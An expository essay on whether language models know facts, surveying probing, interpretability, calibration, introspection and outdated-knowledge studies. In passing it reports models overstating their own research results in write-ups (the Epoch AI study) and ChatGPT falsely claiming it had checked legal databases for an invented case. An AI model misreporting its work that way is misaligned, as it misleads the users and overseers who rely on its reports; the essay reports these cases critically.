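If a model's grip on a fact disappears when someone rephrases it, the model hardly has a lasting belief. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models with four sets of questions. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, inserted negations, and translated sentences into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar the result was, they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the words in a text:

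perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)), where N is the number of tokens

Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered sentences, so their test went beyond whether an old probe still worked on new wording. With Llama 3.1 8B and simple true-or-false statements, all three of their methods scored at least 0.96 on the original wording, but the scores fell steadily as the wording became less familiar. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly as for the whole set, so a correct answer did not indicate a more robust marker of truth. Negation, however, did not lower the scores, which again suggests that the earlier problems with negation came from the probes.

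How much this counts against a skill depends on which changes fall within normal conditions. Few people write like Yoda or scatter punctuation at random, and a failure there resembles the bird-watchers' failure with the tailless bird. But typing errors and French are ordinary, so failing on them is stronger evidence against a skill. Translation did more damage than its effect on perplexity would predict, although the researchers used a machine translator, which may have introduced mistakes.

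The decline also varied widely between models. On the researchers' standardised measure, it was 0.07 for Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, and 1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest they tested. Research on a different model found contrary evidence on languages. When researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. Brittleness is a real problem in the models Haller and colleagues studied, but it is too early to treat it as a general property of language models.

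### Facts that a model does not state

A model can also contain more information than its answers reveal. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave three open models about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, the makers of products, the record labels of musicians and the authors of books. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and used another language model to mark them. If the correct answer had not come up, they added it to the list. They then measured how well different scoring methods ranked the answers:

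K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

Some methods used only the model's output, such as the probability that it would generate an answer or label that answer true. The alternative was a probe of the model's internal activity.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW, which makes an engine called the B58, was by far the most likely answer from Gemma 2 9B, another Google model. The list had two correct and four wrong answers, giving eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, compared with five for the probability of endorsing each answer and three for the probability of writing it.

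Across the experiment, the probe scored on average 40% higher than the best output-based method: 57% higher for Gemma and 14% higher for Llama. On about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge and compare it to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The comparison suits some cases, since all three models were better at endorsing a correct answer than at producing it, just as a person may fail to recall a name but pick it out from a list. Information that affects what a model endorses guides its behaviour to some extent, so it could belong to a functional belief. Belief is a much less natural description when only the probe can extract the information, because the model does nothing with it. A good ranking can also rest on rather weak signals. In the Volvo case,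 the probe gave the best answer a probability of only 0.465.

Newer models appear to store most common facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest encode over 95% of them, and that their mistakes come mainly from failures of recall. These failures are concentrated on rare facts and on questions that reverse the order in which the training text presented a fact. Letting a model write out its thinking before answering can help.

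In Sosa's terms, the seat of a competence can be present even when the performance fails, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. But a reversed question is an ordinary question, so a model that can say who wrote a certain book, but not which book that author wrote, lacks part of the complete competence even if its weights contain the information.

### How a model retrieves a fact

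Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in". In the early layers, attention carries information from "Eiffel" to "Tower", so the activity at "Tower" represents the whole name. In each layer, the calculation after attention works somewhat like a memory. Some of its weights respond to a particular pattern, such as this name, and others add information that training has associated with the pattern. Attention then carries the relevant information to the last word, "in", and the last layer gives "Paris" a high probability.

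Budding describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues altered such a memory by changing a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that someone walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. Davies's account of tacit knowledge predicts that changing one association will change related answers in this way if a single state is their common cause. The experiment does not show that the original fact was stored only in the weights that the researchers changed, since altering one part of a system can override what other parts contribute.

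Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced longer processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a lightweight commercial model. They followed how features, which are patterns of activity that researchers can match with a concept, influence one another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the results. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Dallas being in Texas became active, and these led to features for Austin being the capital of Texas. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

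A model that had only memorised "Austin" as the reply to this question would not have responded in that way. Claude answered correctly, at least in large part, because it represented two facts correctly and combined them. This is about as close as an experiment has come to showing that a true answer manifests a competence. The method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so a direct association between Dallas and Austin might also have contributed.

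### Recognising a name and guessing the rest

The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a group of features that is active by default and leads it to reply that it does not have enough information. When a question mentions a familiar name, like that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names become active and suppress this default. When the question was about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stayed active and Claude declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known names, Claude consistently claimed that Batkin played chess.

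Recognising a name and retrieving facts about its owner are therefore separate processes, and the first can succeed when the second fails. Sometimes, without any interference, Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. The default reply then switches off, and Claude makes up a plausible answer.

Suppose Claude recognises the name of a minor English footballer, has no information about where he was born, and invents the answer "Manchester", which happens to be correct. Claude is then asked about a second footballer, also born in Manchester, and retrieves the fact. The two answers look the same on a test and may sound equally confident, but only the second is true because of the model's skill at recalling such facts, so only the second could be animal knowledge. An intervention could distinguish them, because changing the stored birthplace should change the second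 answer, while Claude has no stored birthplace for the first footballer.

The luck can also come from the user. When researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number and included a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to it. A correct answer reached this way is due to the hint rather than to Claude's skill. When the researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, which is easier, they did find features for the necessary intermediate step, the square root of 64.

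### Good and bad shortcuts

Some shortcuts are compatible with skill. One task in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues was to judge statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". This can be done without counting, by checking whether each city is in France. The truth marker for this task appeared in the early and middle layers, as it did for simple facts, but it appeared much later for longer lists. The model had apparently found the easy method. A person who used it would deserve full credit, because it always works for lists of two.

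Budding gives the example of a vision model that learned a bad shortcut, identifying photographs of horses by detecting a watermark that happened to be on all the horse pictures in the collection. The model did very well on the test pictures because they came from the same collection. Its correct answers on those pictures were not accidental, but a watermark has nothing to do with being a horse. Anyone who wanted a model to recognise horses would count pictures without watermarks as normal, and the method is useless on those.

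The two shortcuts differ in whether the cue stays connected with the truth throughout normal conditions. Looking inside the network can reveal which cue a model uses, but not which conditions are normal. To settle that, we still need one of the approaches based on history, design, habitat or interests.

### World models or rules of thumb

If language models had no world models, all their knowledge would be what Paul calls instrumental. In 2023, Yildirim and Paul treated worldly knowledge in language models as a conjecture, and many critics assume that the models have none. Whether these critics are right depends largely on what a world model is. Millière and Buckner develop an undemanding definition from Yildirim and Paul's article, on which a world model is a set of internal states whose relations match relations in the world, and the system's success depends on that match. A city map meets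 the first part of the definition, and it meets the second when someone uses it to find their way.

Othello-GPT has a world model in this sense. For models trained on ordinary text, the evidence is suggestive but less complete. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes that could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activity of Llama-2 models, and the plotted locations formed a recognisable map of the world. Like any probe result, this shows that the information is present but not how far the model uses it. The Dallas experiment does show a model using geographical information, though only a very small piece of it.

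Neither result concerns the kind of causal model that Yildirim and Paul illustrated with the ball and the box. Goldstein and Levinstein cite some behavioural evidence on causes, in which researchers described improvised objects to GPT-4 and asked whether each counted as, say, a mop. Like people, GPT-4 gave more weight to an object's physical form and actual use than to what its maker had intended. It could have done so by using a causal model of what makes something a mop or by remembering how people talk about mops.

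The assumption that language models have no world models at all is therefore no longer safe, though it is still reasonable to doubt that they have rich ones. Millière and Buckner describe two stricter standards. One requires the representation of the world to be coherent as a whole, and the other requires the system to use it to plan by trying out possible futures before it acts.

Othello-GPT falls short of both. There is no evidence that it plays out future moves. Researchers who examined how it works out the state of the board found that it combines the results of many local rules, which sometimes conflict. One rule might apply only when a player has just moved to a certain edge square and the two squares beside it are occupied. The researchers called this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and found no single compact procedure. Other researchers have found similar incoherence in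 networks trained on street routes.

Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer on planning, at least when it writes verse. Before it started the second line of a couplet, its features for "rabbit", a word that would rhyme, were already active. When researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is clearly planning, although it plans a sentence, not an action in a world it has modelled.

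Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that Othello-GPT has both a board model and rules of thumb, though people who argue about it sometimes treat these as rival explanations. The two are compatible because the editing experiments concern the board model itself, while the bag of heuristics concerns how the network computes it. A network could compute a usable board model with a mixture of inconsistent rules, making mistakes where they disagree.

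### Whether rules of thumb can be a competence

Sosa's definition of a competence allows success to come from several methods, as it often does in human skills. People judge distance from shadows, from which objects hide others and from the difference between what the two eyes see. Each cue can mislead, but we still say that people can see how far away a cup is. Claude's mental arithmetic also combines methods, a rough estimate and a separate calculation of the last digit. A collection of rules can therefore be a competence if, in normal conditions, the rules together succeed often enough and the cues they rely on are connected with the truth.

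Othello-GPT's rules are also quite different from the stored replies in Block's machine, whose successes are due to its programmers. The model learned these rules from particular games, but they produce correct predictions in games nobody has played before.

A patchwork of heuristics makes it harder to know how far a skill extends. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network first memorised the examples, but with more training it switched to a general method that represents each number as a position on a circle and adds by moving round it. Once researchers had identified this method, they had good reason to expect correct answers to sums they had not tested. With a patchwork, success in one case is evidence only about other cases that the same rules cover, and two questions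 that look alike to a person may fall under different rules. GPT-4's trouble with spheres and cubes could be an example.

Rules of thumb are a more serious problem for belief than for skill. Many rules can contribute to a single skill, as they do in human vision, as long as their results combine into one judgment. But if different rules lead the model to place the garden Koraku-en in different cities depending on the question, no single state represents where the garden is. The model might then have a fairly reliable skill at answering questions about gardens but no belief about where Koraku-en is.

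## Tests of whether models know what they know

A model may have a reliable skill but represent that skill inaccurately or not at all. It could then have animal knowledge but not reflective knowledge, which requires an accurate representation of the skill. Studies of whether models "know what they know" test three separable abilities: judging whether an answer is right, describing how one reached it, and detecting one's own internal states. An experienced doctor, for example, may judge well which of her diagnoses are doubtful but give a mistaken account of how she makes them, and she cannot observe her own nerve cells.

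### Judging whether an answer is right

Researchers often ask a model how confident it is in each answer and compare its stated confidence with its accuracy. The model is calibrated if the two match, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The table gives invented figures for three models that each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Calibrated? |
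|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| A | 50% | 50 | 25 | Yes |
| B | 70% | 100 | 70 | Yes |
| C | 90% | 100 | 70 | No, overconfident by 20 points |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never varies, so a user cannot tell which of its answers to trust. If each model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 75%, only Model A's confidence helps it decide when to answer. Model A gives 50 answers, 45 of them right, while Model B gives none and Model C gives all 100, including 30 mistakes.

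Nagel (2024) points out in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning* that the probabilities a network computes for its next token do not measure its confidence. A model can be entirely confident of a fact and still give a low probability to any particular sentence that expresses it, because many other sentences would do as well.

Multiple-choice questions reduce this problem, since the model only has to pick a letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on such questions when they were in the right format. They also had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. They then trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they would know the answer. The models could partly do this for new kinds of question, but their predictions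 there were poorly calibrated. The models are long obsolete, but the result is still a reason not to judge a model's self-assessment from one type of question.

Nagel describes a well-known failure from a year later, when Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to find precedents for a lawsuit against an airline and it invented several. When he asked whether one of them, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, was real, ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases such as Westlaw. It had no access to those databases. Nagel's explanation is that the invented case was already part of the conversation, so a reply supporting it was more predictable than one withdrawing it.

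Later tests have asked models how confident they are in their answers to much harder questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of expert-level questions, found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. But Phan, Gatti and colleagues had rejected questions that leading models answered correctly, so the remaining questions overrepresent the models' mistakes and make almost any model look overconfident.

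OpenAI's SimpleQA results better show how well a model can choose when to abstain. The older o4-mini attempted nearly every question and got 24% right, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 22% of all questions right. If GPT-5-thinking-mini had declined at random and otherwise done about as well as o4-mini, it would have got only about 12% right (0.48 × 24%), so it seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. The comparison is rough, since the newer model may also have known more facts.

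Many models of that time were poor at judging what they knew. On AA-Omniscience, which deducts a point for each wrong answer, most of the first models tested scored no better than they would have by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Self-assessment is harder on long tasks, where success is a matter of degree and the model has to interpret its own experiments. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. The models may have misjudged what they had done, or they may have learned from the research papers in their training text to present results favourably.

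### Describing how an answer came about

The clearest example of a model misdescribing its own method is a simple sum. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It correctly answered 95. By tracing the features that were active, they found two processes running in parallel:

1. One process estimated the total roughly. It treated the sum as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and arrived at something near 92.
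2. The other dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it. Those texts could not teach it to add inside a network, without writing anything down, so it developed its own method during training, and nothing required its explanation to match that method.

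Claude's method is still a skill. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement, and when it predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. So Claude's answer to 36 + 59 was true because of a general ability to add, which is what animal knowledge requires, rather than just a memorised sum. Its false explanation came after the answer and had no part in producing it.

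Models can explain their answers better when they have written out their working, because they can then read it. Nagel gave GPT-4 a word problem about how many pizzas to order for a basketball tournament. It worked step by step to the correct answer, 39, and gave an explanation that matched its steps. When she made it answer the same problem in one short sentence, it answered 61. Asked to explain this, it calculated 41, noted that the figures did not agree, and then arrived at 64. This is only one problem, and GPT-4 is an old model. The good explanation required only an accurate reading of text that was still in the conversation. Even that is not always enough, because a model can take its answer from a hint and write steps that justify it.

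One experiment suggests that a model can sometimes describe its method without such a record. Plunkett and colleagues, whose work Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) discuss in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained models to classify things by giving each of several features a randomly chosen weight. The models then reported these weights accurately. Since the weights were random, the models could not have learned them from what people write about such choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, rather than observing their own decisions as they made them. The difference would hardly matter to a user who wants a correct explanation.

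### Detecting internal states

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that no one else has. A person can tell that she is hungry without observing herself, while other people have to infer it from her behaviour or words. A model's correct statement about itself does not prove that it has such access, because the model might have inferred the statement from its earlier output or from what people have written about language models.

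The evidence is mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of its behaviour, which suggests that it had some information that was not in those records. Song and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in judgments of grammar and found none. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Models can also appear to report how much randomness the software uses to pick their tokens, but these reports follow the style of the text the model has just written, which anyone can read, rather than the actual setting.

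A more direct test is to create an internal state and ask the model whether it notices. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude models in 2025. To find the pattern of activity for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the network's activity after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity after similar requests about other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, and added the pattern to its activity at one layer:

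h′ = h + αv

Here h is the normal activity, v is the pattern for the word and α sets the strength of the injection. Finally, he asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed something before it mentioned the word, and then identify the word correctly. Without the first requirement, it could have started writing about bread and inferred from its own output that the word had been injected. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In the 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not simply make the model say yes, by asking it unrelated questions to which the answer was no.

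In one of the stranger failures, Claude denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" and added that the ocean was calm. Lindsey warns that even in successful trials, Claude may invent details, such as how a thought feels. The experiment supports only Claude's claims that there was an injection and that it was about a particular concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" as Claude's own reply at a point where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude said it had been an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for bread into Claude's activity before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Claude seemed to judge whether it had meant the word by checking it against its earlier activity. This is closer to a useful ability than noticing an injected word, because models in ordinary use have to keep track of what they intended.

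### An alarm without a message

Other researchers soon repeated the main experiment on models that anyone can download. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 words and two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection 54% of the time at its best layer, but named the right word at most 14% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

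When Qwen named the wrong word, it said "apple" 75% of the time, whatever word had been injected. If it had detected roughly what the injected word meant, its mistakes should have been related words, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then make up the rest. Some of the reports may not show even that the model detected something unusual. At one setting, an injection also led Qwen to claim 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with untouched trials suggests.

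In a smaller model, the effect disappeared. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say yes to any question. The increase was almost exactly the same for a question about whether people can breathe underwater without equipment as for the question about injected thoughts. To rule out a general tendency to say yes, they then injected a pattern into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when they injected the pattern in the early layers. The model evidently had some usable information about the injection, although its yes-or-no answers had not shown it.

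Singh and colleagues think that even a large model's success may show only that it recognises an odd situation. They added trials in which they left the network's internals unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. The model still performed near chance when they gave it a separate option for manipulation by the prompt. They argue that a rule that reported an injection whenever the network's activity was unusually strong could pass the original test without representing anything about the network's own states, though they do not claim that models lack introspection.

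Two studies of the mechanism have begun to address this. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found features in Gemma 3 27B that make it deny an injection by default, and others that respond to injected patterns and suppress this denial. Similarly, a familiar name suppresses Claude's default refusal. Before its later training, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the ability to detect them did not come from reading text alone. In another model whose training stages were public, the ability appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified components that affect both whether a model reports a disturbance and where the model locates it. It concludes that models process information about their own states before they answer rather than responding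 by direct reflex, but it calls this only a functional kind of self-monitoring.

Training can also hide the ability. When the researchers in the Gemma study removed the pattern of activity behind the model's refusals, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from none to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that open models carry a signal of earlier injections even while they deny them. So a model's denial that it noticed anything is weak evidence that it didn't, just as its claim to have feelings is weak evidence that it has them.

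*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, but it has only limited relevance to knowledge. A model that can detect an injected pattern might still be unable to tell which of its answers about geography are wrong, just as someone can notice that she is dizzy without knowing whether she is reading a map correctly.

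### Whether reflection improves knowledge

If models are often poor at all this, it matters how much they are missing. Sosa calls reflective knowledge "more admirable" than animal knowledge, and thinks that reflection can make people's beliefs more reliable. Hilary Kornblith denies that it does. Perrine, in *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge*, sets out his argument as follows:

1. Reflective knowledge is better than animal knowledge only if reflection produces more reliable beliefs.
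2. Reflection does not produce more reliable beliefs.
3. So reflective knowledge is not better than animal knowledge.

Kornblith supports the second premise with psychological evidence. When people ask themselves why they believe something, they often invent reasons that played no part in forming the belief, and end up more confident but no more accurate. He thinks reflection is one mental process among others, with no special power to correct the rest. He also doubts that Sosa has identified a separate kind of knowledge. One could equally define "consultative knowledge" as what people know after checking with their friends, but that would not make it a new kind of knowledge.

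Perrine replies that people can benefit from reflection without understanding how their minds work. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice that the car sounds odd and take it to a mechanic. Someone who remembers that John has often been wrong can stop relying on him. Perrine also rejects the first premise, because reflection can make beliefs more coherent and help people explain them to others. Kornblith answers that this improves what else a person knows without improving the original belief.

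In his reply, Perrine reads Sosa's reflective knowledge as requiring only a rough idea of where one's beliefs come from and how far to trust them, such as knowing that one sees badly in the rain. Claude's false explanation that it carried the 1 would therefore not prevent it from having reflective knowledge that 36 + 59 = 95, but Claude would still need a competent sense that it can add two-digit numbers. If it were just as confident about multiplying ten-digit numbers in one step, and usually got them wrong, that would be much better evidence that it lacked such a sense.

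Abstention is a different problem for Kornblith. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, apparently because it declined the right questions. If so, some form of self-assessment made the beliefs it expressed more reliable as a group. Kornblith could accept this and still say that the model only withheld its worst answers, without improving any individual answer. But the same is true of a person who learns to keep quiet about subjects she doesn't understand, and it would be odd to deny that this makes her more reliable. He could more plausibly say that the improvement comes from another reliable process, which is not better than others merely because it concerns the model itself.

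Nagel takes a position between the two. She agrees with Kornblith that reflection works worst when people need it most, and thinks that GPT-4's explanation of its wrong answer about the pizzas fits this pattern. But people who have just worked through a problem can remember the steps and report them correctly. In her view, people learned to give reasons mainly for one another's benefit. They tend to look for arguments that support what they already believe, but are much better at finding mistakes in other people's arguments, so an explanation can improve a group's beliefs even if it doesn't improve those of the person who gives it. If that also holds for models, a second model may judge an answer better than the model that produced it.

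She also points out that people feel they have direct access to their reasons even when they are making them up. This weakens any argument that a model cannot know things because it misdescribes how it thinks, since by that standard people would know much less than they seem to. Such misdescription is still a good reason for users not to accept a model's account of its own reasoning without other evidence.

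### Knowing full well

Sosa's idea of knowing full well is more useful for studying language models than the general question of whether reflection is admirable. On his account, a second skill, at judging the risks, must guide the attempt, so having both skills is not enough. If Sosa's archer Diana judges distance very well but tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot, a hit shows only how well she shoots.

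Answering a question is like taking the shot, and abstaining is like holding fire. For a model to know something full well, it would have to meet three conditions:

- Its answer is true because of its skill in the subject.
- It has a reliable way of telling whether it is likely to be right.
- That assessment guides its decision to answer.

A refusal does not count as knowledge of the answer, because the model has expressed no belief to assess. But if a model tends to refuse questions it would get wrong, that is evidence that it is selective about the answers it does give. A model that declined all medical questions on its developer's instructions would not provide this evidence.

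Claude 3.5 Haiku partly meets the third condition, because its features for known names help determine whether it answers. These features meet the second condition less well, since they respond only to whether a name is familiar. People have a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues mention research by Asher Koriat, which found that people judge how well they will remember something partly from superficial signs such as familiarity. Such signs can still support a skill if they usually coincide with having the right answer, but a person or model that relies on them will make mistakes when they don't.

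A critic might object that a model could judge its chances of being right without knowing anything about itself. It could have learned that questions about obscure dates are hard for language models in general, and decline them for that reason. Researchers could test this by training a separate program to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will be right. If the program does as well as the model, the model's abstentions are not evidence of privileged access to its own knowledge. They could still show skill on Sosa's theory. Similarly, a doctor who refers all patients with a rare disease to a specialist may do so because the disease is difficult for any general practitioner, but she has still judged competently when to rely on her own diagnosis.

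Judging how much risk is acceptable is a harder problem. A guess that is 60% likely to be right may be worth making in a quiz but not when someone asks about the dose of a drug. A model that answered only at higher confidence when mistakes would do more harm would therefore give better evidence of this second skill than one that refused a fixed share of questions. Scoring that rewards guesses encourages models to guess even when a mistake would be serious.

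A model could know some things full well and have only animal knowledge of others. It may know full well that Paris is the capital of France, provided that it would have declined to name the capital of an invented country. Epoch AI's results are a reason to doubt that a model judges its chances of being right nearly as well when it reports that its own research has succeeded.

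## Experiments that change the surroundings

A language model may answer well until something around it changes, such as who holds an office or the user's attitude. If it then starts to fail, it may never have had the skill its earlier success suggested, it may have a skill that the new situation blocks, or its skill may be working as usual in surroundings that now lead it to false answers. Virtue reliabilists need to know which has happened, because the earlier correct answers could have been knowledge in the last two cases but not in the first.

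Researchers can test whether a failing model still has a skill by restoring the missing condition, without retraining the model, and checking whether it succeeds again. The task has to stay the same, and the restored condition must not give away the answer. Success can return even if the ability is narrow, just as a tourist who has memorised one route to the station will manage again when the roadworks end, without knowing her way around the town. If nothing restores success, the skill is probably absent, although researchers may have overlooked the right condition. If success returns, they still have to work out why the model failed. The skill was blocked if the model had what it needed but did not use it, and misled if the model's usual way of answering ran normally on false or outdated information.

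### A change of office-holder

Pope Francis died in April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public service media organisations in 18 countries checked four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all told some of the journalists that Francis was Pope after Leo had replaced him (RNZ, 2025).

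Suppose a model's training text ended in 2024. The model learned from reliable sources that Francis was pope, and it may well have known this. After Francis's death in April 2025, the model still answers that he is pope. We cannot restore the earlier situation, but we can ask the model who was pope in January 2025. If it answers correctly, its skill at recalling office-holders is intact, and its answer about the present is false because the world changed.

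This judgement is rather lenient. Someone who comes back from a year in Antarctica realises that her news is old and allows for it. Skill at answering questions about the present should include a similar allowance, but models do not seem to have a consistent estimate of the current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked open models about the latest holders of recurring titles. Versions trained to follow instructions declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the answer that was current at the end of training for only 25%. Their answers did not point to a single year.

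A model may nevertheless contain some sign that a fact is out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six models to detect whether a fact had changed since the end of training. The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95, while methods based on uncertainty or correctness stayed near 0.5, which is chance. The researchers also gave the same questions to pairs of models in which only one had finished training before the fact changed. The probe score was higher for that model at least 97.5% of the time.

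A model cannot have read about events after its training, so the probe may be detecting a feature correlated with later changes, such as how long a person had already held the office. The signal was normally too weak to affect the answer, so it is a poor candidate for a functional belief that the information is old.

### Newer facts that a model does not use

Other outdated answers may occur because the training text contains both the old fact and the new one, and the model produces the old one by default. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* on 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of government, chief executives and football coaches. They compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new names, first for a plain question and then for one that began with a date.

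In 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could clearly produce the newer name, it still preferred the older one by default. Adding a one-line date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts without retraining, so the models already had the information and the plain question did not bring it out. But the same models preferred the older name in over half of all records, so failure to use a newer fact they had learned explains only a minority of their outdated preferences.

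The pattern is much stronger for a recent reform in Vietnam, which reduced the country's 63 provinces to 34 on July 1, 2025. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province old addresses now belonged to. When the question mentioned the reform, 20 models were right at least half the time, which Phan and Nguyen counted as knowing about it. When the question gave no hint, 14 of those 20 named only the new province for at most 11% of the addresses. With a date at the start of the question, six of the 20 were right every time.

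Giving only a date is a fairer test than mentioning the reform, because a model told about a reorganisation can guess that a province has merged with a neighbour. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass, went from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reform. It and two similar models stayed between 1% and 8% when the question gave only a date, so they were apparently guessing when the reform was mentioned.

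Where the date appears also matters. Developers often put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When the system prompt stated the current date and reasoning was switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the question itself began with "as of" and the date, and the models could reason, 7 of 8 never gave the old province alone.

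The clearest case is Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model from Meta whose software normally inserts the date. It gave only the new province for 55% of the addresses with the date and 9% without it. When Phan and Nguyen inserted a date from before the reform, 99% of its answers gave only the old province. The weights were the same each time, so the model had the skill throughout, and the missing date had kept the model from using it.

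Answering from the old map was somewhat reasonable, because the questions used old addresses, which name districts that no longer exist. When Phan and Nguyen used a ward's new name instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first at least 85% of the time. Other models, including DeepSeek's, still mostly gave the old province.

### How far web search helps

Web search can give a model current information without retraining it. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as footballers' clubs and warnings on drug labels. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's lighter models, answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly. With its own web search, it correctly answered 93.5% of the questions it didn't decline. Seven model configurations that received the same search results scored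 between 85.8% and 95.4%.

These successes show skill at finding and using sources, not prior knowledge of the answers, which search supplied. The remaining failures show where that skill fails. Luna, for example, had to say whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and said yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Across the seven configurations, 6.4% of answers were outdated when a model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it.

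Walters and colleagues put the right page directly into the prompt to test whether the models could use it. On 50 outdated claims about sport, this reduced the mistakes of gemma-4-31b, an open model from Google, from 14 to none. The model had not opened a page in any of those 14 cases, so it had the skill to read one but had not used it. The smaller qwen3-8b still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its prompt.

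In some of qwen3-8b's failures on a related task, the footballer's new club ranked above the old one in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it just before the answer. The researchers observed this without intervening, so it does not establish the cause. But it suggests that the model had taken in the new information and older information overrode it, a problem that moving the page into the prompt would not fix.

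### Forced detours

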